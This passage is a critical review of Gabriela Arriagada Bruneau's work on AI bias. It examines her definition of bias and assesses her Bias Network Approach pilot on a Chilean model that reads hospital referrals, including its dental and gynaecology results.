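However, her word "filter" makes discrimination sound more innocent than "bias" does. Some of the filters that Fabi and Hagendorff suggest look risky. They expect text by people who aren't professional writers to be of lower quality, so a developer who followed their advice might remove much of the dialect and everyday speech that a chatbot has to understand. For the self-driving car, they list traits that research links to crashes, including low income and poor mental health, and suggest that companies could detect many such traits digitally. A company that excluded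 drivers on those grounds would discriminate against careful drivers who happen to be poor.

She could answer that such a selection is a bias because it distorts. That seems right, but then a team has to check each filter for distortion before deciding whether to call it a bias.

### Unforeseen effects and watchful developers

Arriagada Bruneau also complains that Fabi and Hagendorff hardly discuss the risks of their proposals. A bias that a team introduces to help one group of patients might harm another, and once many hospitals use the system, feedback loops can make the harm larger and harder to predict.

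One of her examples is a network that appeared to read X-rays well but failed on images from a new hospital, because it had been relying on a metal token that marked where each scan came from. Fabi and Hagendorff describe this kind of shortcut as rational in its original setting, where it produced accurate answers. Her objection is convincing, because a hospital wants a model that can detect pneumonia, and patients could be harmed if staff trusted one that could only identify where a scan was taken.

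But nobody put that shortcut there on purpose, so the example is weak evidence about biases that developers introduce deliberately and test. The wider argument about unforeseen effects applies just as much to the corrections she accepts. Adding 4,000 pictures of dark skin has the same consequences whether a team calls it a bias or a methodological choice. Leaving a dataset alone can have unforeseen effects too. The risk of such effects is a good reason to test every change of this kind and monitor the results after release, but it does not show that "bias" should be a negative word.

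Arriagada Bruneau also argues that the wording matters, because developers who hear that some biases are good will be less watchful. This is plausible, but she gives no direct evidence for it. A researcher could test it by giving two groups of developers the same project, describing a choice as a "useful bias" to one group and as a "correction" to the other, and counting the problems each group finds. The result could go either way, since developers who think of bias as shameful may be slower to admit to it. Antony thinks that understanding when bias helps people makes it easier to act when it doesn't.

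Arriagada Bruneau assumes for the sake of argument that bias is not necessarily negative, and asks whether the neutral or the negative view of bias is more useful for the Bias Network Approach (BNA). She chooses the negative view because she thinks it prudent for people who build high-stakes systems. She does not claim to have refuted the neutral view, so a reader who agrees with Antony about human learning could accept her conclusion.

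Later in the chapter she is less cautious, saying that there are no "good biases", only biases that people have put to a new use and helpful choices that were never biases. She allows developers to redirect a bias only if they can accurately predict and control its effects. This condition is very demanding, since she also says that biases are unpredictable by nature.

The chapter also differs from her early project, where she called algorithms and datasets "merely biased", which suggests that bias alone is not a moral failing. By the final thesis, she wants developers to treat bias as morally undesirable in itself.

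### The definition

Arriagada Bruneau bases her definition on three properties from *Pseudo AI Bias* (Zhai and Krajcik, 2022). A bias involves a deviation from the truth, the deviation is systematic rather than random, and it tends to favour or disfavour someone or something. She defines an AI bias as an error or deviation that arises from such a tendency and affects individuals, groups or other elements of the AI ecosystem. She uses "AI ecosystem" to mean the people and institutions around a system as well as its software and data.

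The hospital's model has all three properties. It misses rural patients who are ill, it keeps doing so, and its errors favour city patients.

The third property helps with a problem for Kelly's account. The reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that someone who always makes the same mistake in long division departs systematically from a standard but is not biased. Arriagada Bruneau can agree, because the mistake favours nobody. It is harder to classify a basketball referee who always blames the attacker when the defender is at fault. The reviewer considers this referee incompetent rather than biased, since both teams suffer equally. But the calls favour defenders, and Arriagada Bruneau's definition does not settle whether defenders count as a relevant group.

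Zhai and Krajcik developed the three properties for a very different purpose. They think critics often accuse AI of bias without good grounds, and they use the properties to reject some of these accusations. One of their cases is Amazon's recruiting tool, which reportedly favoured men. They say nobody can call it biased without knowing how many men and women applied and how often the tool was wrong about each group. Arriagada Bruneau treats recruitment software that learns to prefer men from past hiring as a clear example of bias, so her conclusion depends on more than the three properties.

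### Three difficulties

The main difficulty is that the "truth" in a dataset can itself record injustice. Zhai and Krajcik ask what follows if AI accurately predicts something unjust, and they discuss COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but it was twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants as higher risk. Black defendants were also re-arrested more often, and Zhai and Krajcik conclude that the tool raised "fairness concerns, instead of bias".

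They offer this as a defence of the tool, but it can also support an objection to the definition. Suppose that 1,000 people leave prison in each of two districts, and 200 in each commit another crime. The police patrol one district heavily and arrest 120 of the 200 there, but only 60 of the 200 in the other. A model that predicts re-arrest rates of 12% and 6% matches the records exactly, so measured against them it shows no deviation and therefore no bias.

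The natural reply is that the team has chosen the wrong truth. The court wants to know who will reoffend, and that rate is 20% in both districts, so the model is wrong about both and makes the heavily policed one look twice as dangerous. This reply works whenever better information would expose the error, even if that information is hard to get, but it fails if injustice has changed the facts. Suppose people in a poor district default on loans more often because local employers underpay them. A bank's model could predict this perfectly, and better measurement would not reveal any deviation.

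Elsewhere in the chapter, Arriagada Bruneau describes AI biases as systematic departures from "justified norms". The bank's model can count as biased under this description if there is a justified norm against penalizing people for having been underpaid. But the bank could say that the justified norm is to lend to people who are likely to repay, which its model follows exactly. To decide between these two positions, she needs an account of which norms are justified, and people can reasonably disagree about that because they disagree about justice.

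In her defence, a team does not need a complete theory of justice to make progress. Almost everyone agrees that a hospital should find ill patients wherever they live, and that is enough to identify the fault in its model. Kelly's account depends on norms in the same way, as would most accounts that treat bias as a failing. A team could also write down the norm it is using so that others can challenge it. This is a good answer for the hospital, but it does not help much with the bank, where people disagree about the norm itself.

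The wording about norms also creates a problem for her wider argument, in which she wants to keep bias and fairness conceptually independent. Under this wording, departures from norms lead to outcomes that are unfair, inaccurate or otherwise flawed as knowledge. People may therefore have to decide whether a system's results are unfair before they can tell whether it is biased.

She can reply that unfairness is only one of the possible results of bias. A model that consistently overestimates the size of tumours on scans from one brand of machine is biased, even if it treats no group of patients unfairly. Unfairness can also occur without bias. The reviewer of Kelly's book recalls the football coach Vince Lombardi, who, according to one of his players, treated everyone the same, "like dogs". So bias and unfairness are still different things, and the absence of bias doesn't imply fairness. But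 they aren't fully independent, because unfairness is still part of what she means by bias.

Arriagada Bruneau could restore the independence by keeping the three properties and dropping the clause about outcomes. She would then have to say that the bank's accurate model is not biased, which may be her best option. She could still call the bank's use of the model unfair, making the case a good example of unfairness without bias. A team looking only for biases would miss this problem, but the BNA could include it because it also maps people's decisions, such as the decision to lend according to predicted default.

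## The hospital waiting list study and the work that followed

The Bias Network Approach (BNA) is a guided conversation between a development team and outside experts, whom Arriagada Bruneau calls prompters. The prompters ask how the team made its decisions and draw a map of how those decisions, the project's biases and its practical limits affect one another. Arriagada Bruneau, Claudia López and Alexandra Davidoff tested the method in a pilot on a Chilean project that uses AI to read hospital referrals. They published the results in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2025, and Arriagada Bruneau's thesis contains a longer account.

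### How the method works

Before the two groups meet, the developers write a summary of the project and of their own experience. The prompters study it and prepare questions. In the interview, the prompters take the team through the AI pipeline. At each step they show the developers some biases that researchers often associate with that step and ask open questions, such as how the team's definition of the problem affected the data it collected. The prompters should not suggest answers or grade the team, but if they think the developers have missed something serious, they can add it to an alternative version of the map. Afterwards the team keeps the map up to date and can ask for another session.

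The map follows the pipeline and uses different colours for technical, societal and cognitive biases. It also includes decisions by the developers or by outsiders, such as a ministry, and material limitations, such as a shortage of data, money or staff. A direct link means that one item causes another, while an indirect link means a looser influence. Links can go from a later stage of the pipeline to an earlier one. They lead to two outcomes: what the model does before release, and what happens once people use it.

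In the invented hospital from the earlier sections, the lack of rural doctors would be a material limitation directly linked to the missing records. Treating recorded need as real need would be a decision. Both the limitation and the decision would lead to a model that misses rural patients.

Arriagada Bruneau wants prompters to have a background in a field such as philosophy, sociology or psychology. Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues also recommend including someone with technical training in AI. Prompters can work at the same institution as the developers, as long as they are not part of the team.

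### The waiting list project

Chile guarantees timely care for certain conditions, including most types of cancer and diabetes. People who need a specialist for anything else join a general waiting list. In 2017 more than 1.5 million people were on it, and the average wait was over 400 days.

Referrals contain free text, which makes it hard for the Ministry of Health to count what people are waiting for. In 2022, Báez and colleagues described a language model that finds seven kinds of information in these texts, including diseases, body parts, medications and procedures. A phrase with one label can contain a phrase with another. For example, "pain in the right knee" describes a symptom and contains the body part "right knee". The team therefore trained a separate model for each kind of information.

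The team used Chile's Transparency Law to ask 29 health services for their referrals. Of these, 23 agreed and supplied 5,157,902 referrals from 2008 to 2018. The team selected 5,000 referrals for annotators to label by hand, and a panel of four researchers settled the final labels.

| | Medical | Dental |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all referrals | 88% | 12% |
| Referrals in the annotated set | 2,933 | 2,067 |
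| Share of the annotated set | 59% | 41% |

The finished model had an F1 score of 80.27 out of 100. This score combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the pilot, Arriagada Bruneau, López and Davidoff interviewed three of the project's five researchers for two hours. One worked in applied mathematics and healthcare AI, one was a computer science engineer, and one was a dentist who specialised in medical informatics. Two also joined a 90-minute follow-up. Arriagada Bruneau and Davidoff sorted the transcripts into 46 codes, each for a source of bias, and grouped these into seven themes. The model was not yet in use in the health system, so the developers mostly looked back at how they had built it.

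### Short notes and dental patients

One chain on the map begins with a material limitation. The team started during the pandemic without an agreement with the ministry, and health services could refuse data requests that would take too much time. "So, we had to beg," recalled Developer B (the published accounts identify the three developers only as A, B and C). The developers took whatever data they received, and its quality varied widely. Arriagada Bruneau adds that some providers keep part of their waiting list on paper to look more efficient in official figures.

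Because these records were uneven, the developers annotated only diagnoses of more than 100 characters. That left 107,235 of 994,946 distinct entries, or about 11%. Dental notes tend to be shorter, so this rule probably excluded more of them. But the developers also selected 2,067 dental referrals for annotation, while a proportional sample of 5,000 would have included about 600.

The extra dental referrals don't make up for the length rule, because they are all long. The model was trained on plenty of dental text but no notes as short as "caries, lower molar", and it may handle such notes badly. Its F1 score would not show this, since the team also used the annotated referrals to evaluate the model. It helps to consider the two decisions together, because someone who checked only the number of dental referrals would conclude that dental patients were well represented.

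We can't tell how much harm the length rule did, because neither account of the pilot includes the number of dental entries it removed. Developer C said that medical diagnoses averaged 42 words and dental ones 28. But 28 words of Spanish usually have well over 100 characters, so these averages probably describe the notes that the rule kept. The team could measure the harm by annotating a few hundred short dental notes and running the model on them.

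### Was the extra dental data a bias?

During the interview, Developer A suggested that the team might have introduced a bias by including so many dental referrals. The developers had wanted to include them because many people on the list need dental care and because a dentist was available to help. Developer C did not remember any conscious decision about it.

This is a difficult case for Arriagada Bruneau's distinction between biases and corrective choices. Adding dental referrals, at least if it helped the model read dental notes, looks much like adding pictures of dark skin, which she does not count as a bias. Yet she reports Developer A's remark as an example of the team recognising a possible bias.

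The answer again depends on how people use the data. Suppose the model's F1 score is 90 on dental referrals and 73 on medical ones. If we treat its overall F1 as an average weighted by the share of each referral type, it would score about 80 on the annotated set, where 41% of referrals are dental, but only about 75 on the real list, where 12% are. The extra dental data could make the model better at reading dental notes but also make its overall score misleading. Reporting separate scores for medical and dental referrals would fix the misleading score while keeping the extra data for training.

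The team's intentions also do not settle whether the oversampling was a bias, since the developers had mixed motives and remembered the choice differently. The BNA does not require an answer. The prompters can enter the oversampling on the map as a decision and link it to its good and bad effects, which seems more useful than deciding whether to call it "bias".

### Why the model struggled with gynaecology

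The map also links poor results in gynaecology to the way health workers write their notes. Developer B said the model worked well on average but was right only about a third of the time on gynaecological referrals. An overall score can hide a failure like this. If gynaecology made up 5% of the test cases and the model scored 33 on them, it would need to average only about 83 on the other specialties to reach 80 overall.

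Developer B had asked some physicians about the problem. In most specialties a doctor writes the diagnosis, but in gynaecology midwives or nurses usually fill in the referral, often without a diagnosis. When male doctors do write one, the developer said, they tend to play down symptoms or use vague terms such as "the region". Arriagada Bruneau connects this to professional hierarchies and the undervaluing of women's health. She also points out that municipalities fund primary care, so richer ones can afford better record-keeping.

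This is a plausible explanation, but the pilot did not test it. The annotated set may instead have contained too few gynaecological referrals. Arriagada Bruneau is also inconsistent about who avoids clinical terms. She mostly reports the developer's complaint about male doctors, but in one passage of the thesis she attributes the habit to midwives. The difference matters for fixing the problem, and comparing the model's errors on notes by midwives, nurses and doctors would help settle who avoids the terms.

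If the ministry used the model to decide where to send specialists, and the model often failed to recognise gynaecological conditions, the need for gynaecologists would look smaller than it is.

### Professional bias

Developer B admitted the team had cared only about getting the best F1 score. The developers had not asked how it would help "the lady waiting for medical care to fix her eyesight". Arriagada Bruneau calls this professional bias, a slant in decisions that comes from the training and habits of a profession. She thinks researchers on AI bias have neglected it, and that the usual three categories do not capture it well.

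She draws on two ideas to explain it. In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1998), the philosopher Michael Davis describes the "microscopic vision" of engineers, who learn to break a problem into small parts and notice details that others miss. Davis considers this a valuable skill, unlike near-sightedness, but engineers can't see the surroundings while using it, so they need to look up from the microscope. Polyakova (2014) describes "professional deformation", in which a job gradually changes how people think, communicate and see others, and even what they value.

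Arriagada Bruneau treats the two ideas as complementary, but they suggest different remedies. If Davis is right, a good conversation may be enough to make engineers consider more than their technical work, but if the job has changed their values, they probably need different training or incentives at work. The pilot gives some support to Davis, because the developers did discuss the wider health system when asked about it, but it does not show whether they kept doing so afterwards.

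Arriagada Bruneau avoids saying that all engineers think this way, noting that civil and environmental engineers, for example, learn to assess wider risks. Professional habits can also help a team. Developer B said that everyone came from an engineering-related background, but one of the three interviewees was a dentist, which was partly why the team included so much dental data. A midwife on the team might have noticed the trouble with gynaecology earlier.

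It is less clear that the developers' focus on F1 is itself a bias. Arriagada Bruneau defines bias as involving a systematic error or deviation, and someone can care too much about a score without being wrong about anything it measures. It seems more accurate to call this focus a source of bias, like a shortage of data. It would be no less important, because the BNA maps sources of bias too.

### How strong is the evidence?

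The developers liked the method. Developer A valued the outsiders' questions and thought the conversation and the map worked well together. Developer B found it overwhelming to think about so many biases, but said the map helped people not to get lost. The discussions also revealed problems with the model's future use. The team had trained only a few people at the ministry, had not planned a way for users to report errors, and did not know who the final users would be.

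These are useful results from a short exercise, but they are weak evidence that the BNA works better than other methods. The pilot had no comparison group and involved only one team, which already had ethical concerns about its research. Arriagada Bruneau and her colleagues report no measured change in the model. They also ran the sessions and analysed the answers themselves, and developers may be reluctant to criticise a method in front of the people who invented it. The two projects also had personal ties. Arriagada Bruneau's CV lists a study of healthcare AI, from September 2023 to January 2025, with López and Jocelyn Dunstan, a co-author of the paper on the waiting list model.

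The developers also knew many of the facts before the interview. Their 2022 paper, for instance, gave the numbers of medical and dental referrals. The session seems to have helped them see why those numbers mattered, which is valuable, but two hours with a good checklist or a colleague from another department might have done the same. A fairer test would be to give similar teams either the BNA or a checklist, then compare the problems they found and what they changed. It would also help to check whether a later version of this team's model did better on short dental notes and gynaecology.

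Arriagada Bruneau accepts much of this. She says the results do not generalise and wants more case studies, but she also claims to see "universal benefits" in the results, which goes further than one pilot can support. She acknowledges that the waiting list team had unusually good records. Prompters would find it much harder to trace decisions that nobody wrote down.

Arriagada Bruneau calls the dependence on outside experts an important pitfall, but thinks the benefits can justify it. The pilot took each of the three prompters about eight hours, including preparation, and the developers about three hours. That is little time for a model that could affect a national waiting list. A company with dozens of projects would need many more prompters, though she suggests it could form an internal group.

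Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues also expect that teams could learn to run the discussions themselves after several sessions. This is possible, but the pilot gives a reason to doubt it, because Developer C said the team had never had such a discussion when it was so focused on technical work. The outsiders may therefore be the hardest part of the method for a team to do without. The sessions also included no patients, and none of the midwives and nurses whose notes the developers discussed.

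### Who is responsible?

In the last main chapter of the thesis, Arriagada Bruneau uses Ibo van de Poel's distinction between forward-looking responsibility, a duty to bring something about, and backward-looking responsibility, accountability for what has already happened. She thinks developers are responsible for what they can control and foresee. They need not be experts on society, but they should consult people who are, record their decisions and report biases they cannot remove. The waiting list developers, for example, could not change how doctors write, but they could warn the ministry about gynaecology. Prompters have a duty to prepare well, and may need to report a team that ignores serious problems. Companies should check that their teams use the method properly, universities should teach and fund it, and professional bodies could add it to their codes of ethics. She does not offer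 a test for negligence, but expects the map to help people work out who knew what. This could also discourage a company from making a map, since one that shows a known bias could be used against it in court. She responds to such worries by saying that careful records can help a company comply with new laws and earn its customers' trust.

### Work since the pilot

Arriagada Bruneau has since written more about power and public policy. In *Descolonizar la Ética de Inteligencia Artificial para Políticas Públicas Inclusivas* (2025), she argues that Latin American governments rely too heavily on ethical frameworks from richer countries. She draws on the philosopher Jonathan Piedra, who criticises the usual principles for assuming an individualist view of ethics. Piedra's alternatives include *Sumak Kawsay*, or "good living", an idea from Ecuador and Bolivia that emphasises community, interdependence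 and harmony with nature.

The article presents the BNA as a way to map biases without isolating them. Arriagada-Bruneau also wants affected communities to help define the problem and decide whether AI is a suitable solution, which goes beyond what the pilot attempted. One of her examples is Chile's Sistema Alerta Niñez, which uses predictive models to identify children whose rights may be at risk. She cites a report by the researchers and activists Paz Peña and Joana Varón, who object that such systems put poor families under surveillance. More accurate predictions would not answer that objection. It could come up in a BNA session, but only if a participant was willing to question the whole project.

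She also describes Chile's debate over an AI law, in which companies argued that voluntary ethical principles could make strict regulation unnecessary. Critics called this "ethics washing". The same criticism could apply to the BNA if a company used it to avoid regulation, since the method is voluntary. Arriagada Bruneau answers that ethics should inform public policy, and calls for rules that require audits and transparency.

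Teaching is another way to reach developers, ideally before they form the habits that worry her. In a 2024 article, she and Javiera Arias use feminist work on science and data to recommend how to include AI ethics in the curriculum. Her books include *Los sesgos del algoritmo* (2024), on algorithmic bias, and *La violencia discursiva de los datos* (2025), on disability, AI and ethics. She also published *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence and IT* (2025) with López and Mendoza.

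The publications in Arriagada Bruneau's March 2026 CV do not include a second case study of the BNA, but she has continued to work on the theory behind it. Her profile page at the Institute of Applied Ethics, *Gabriela Arriagada-Bruneau*, lists a paper under review that proposes a sociotechnical solution to the "isolationist problem". She also leads the ethics group for Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence is developing for Latin America.
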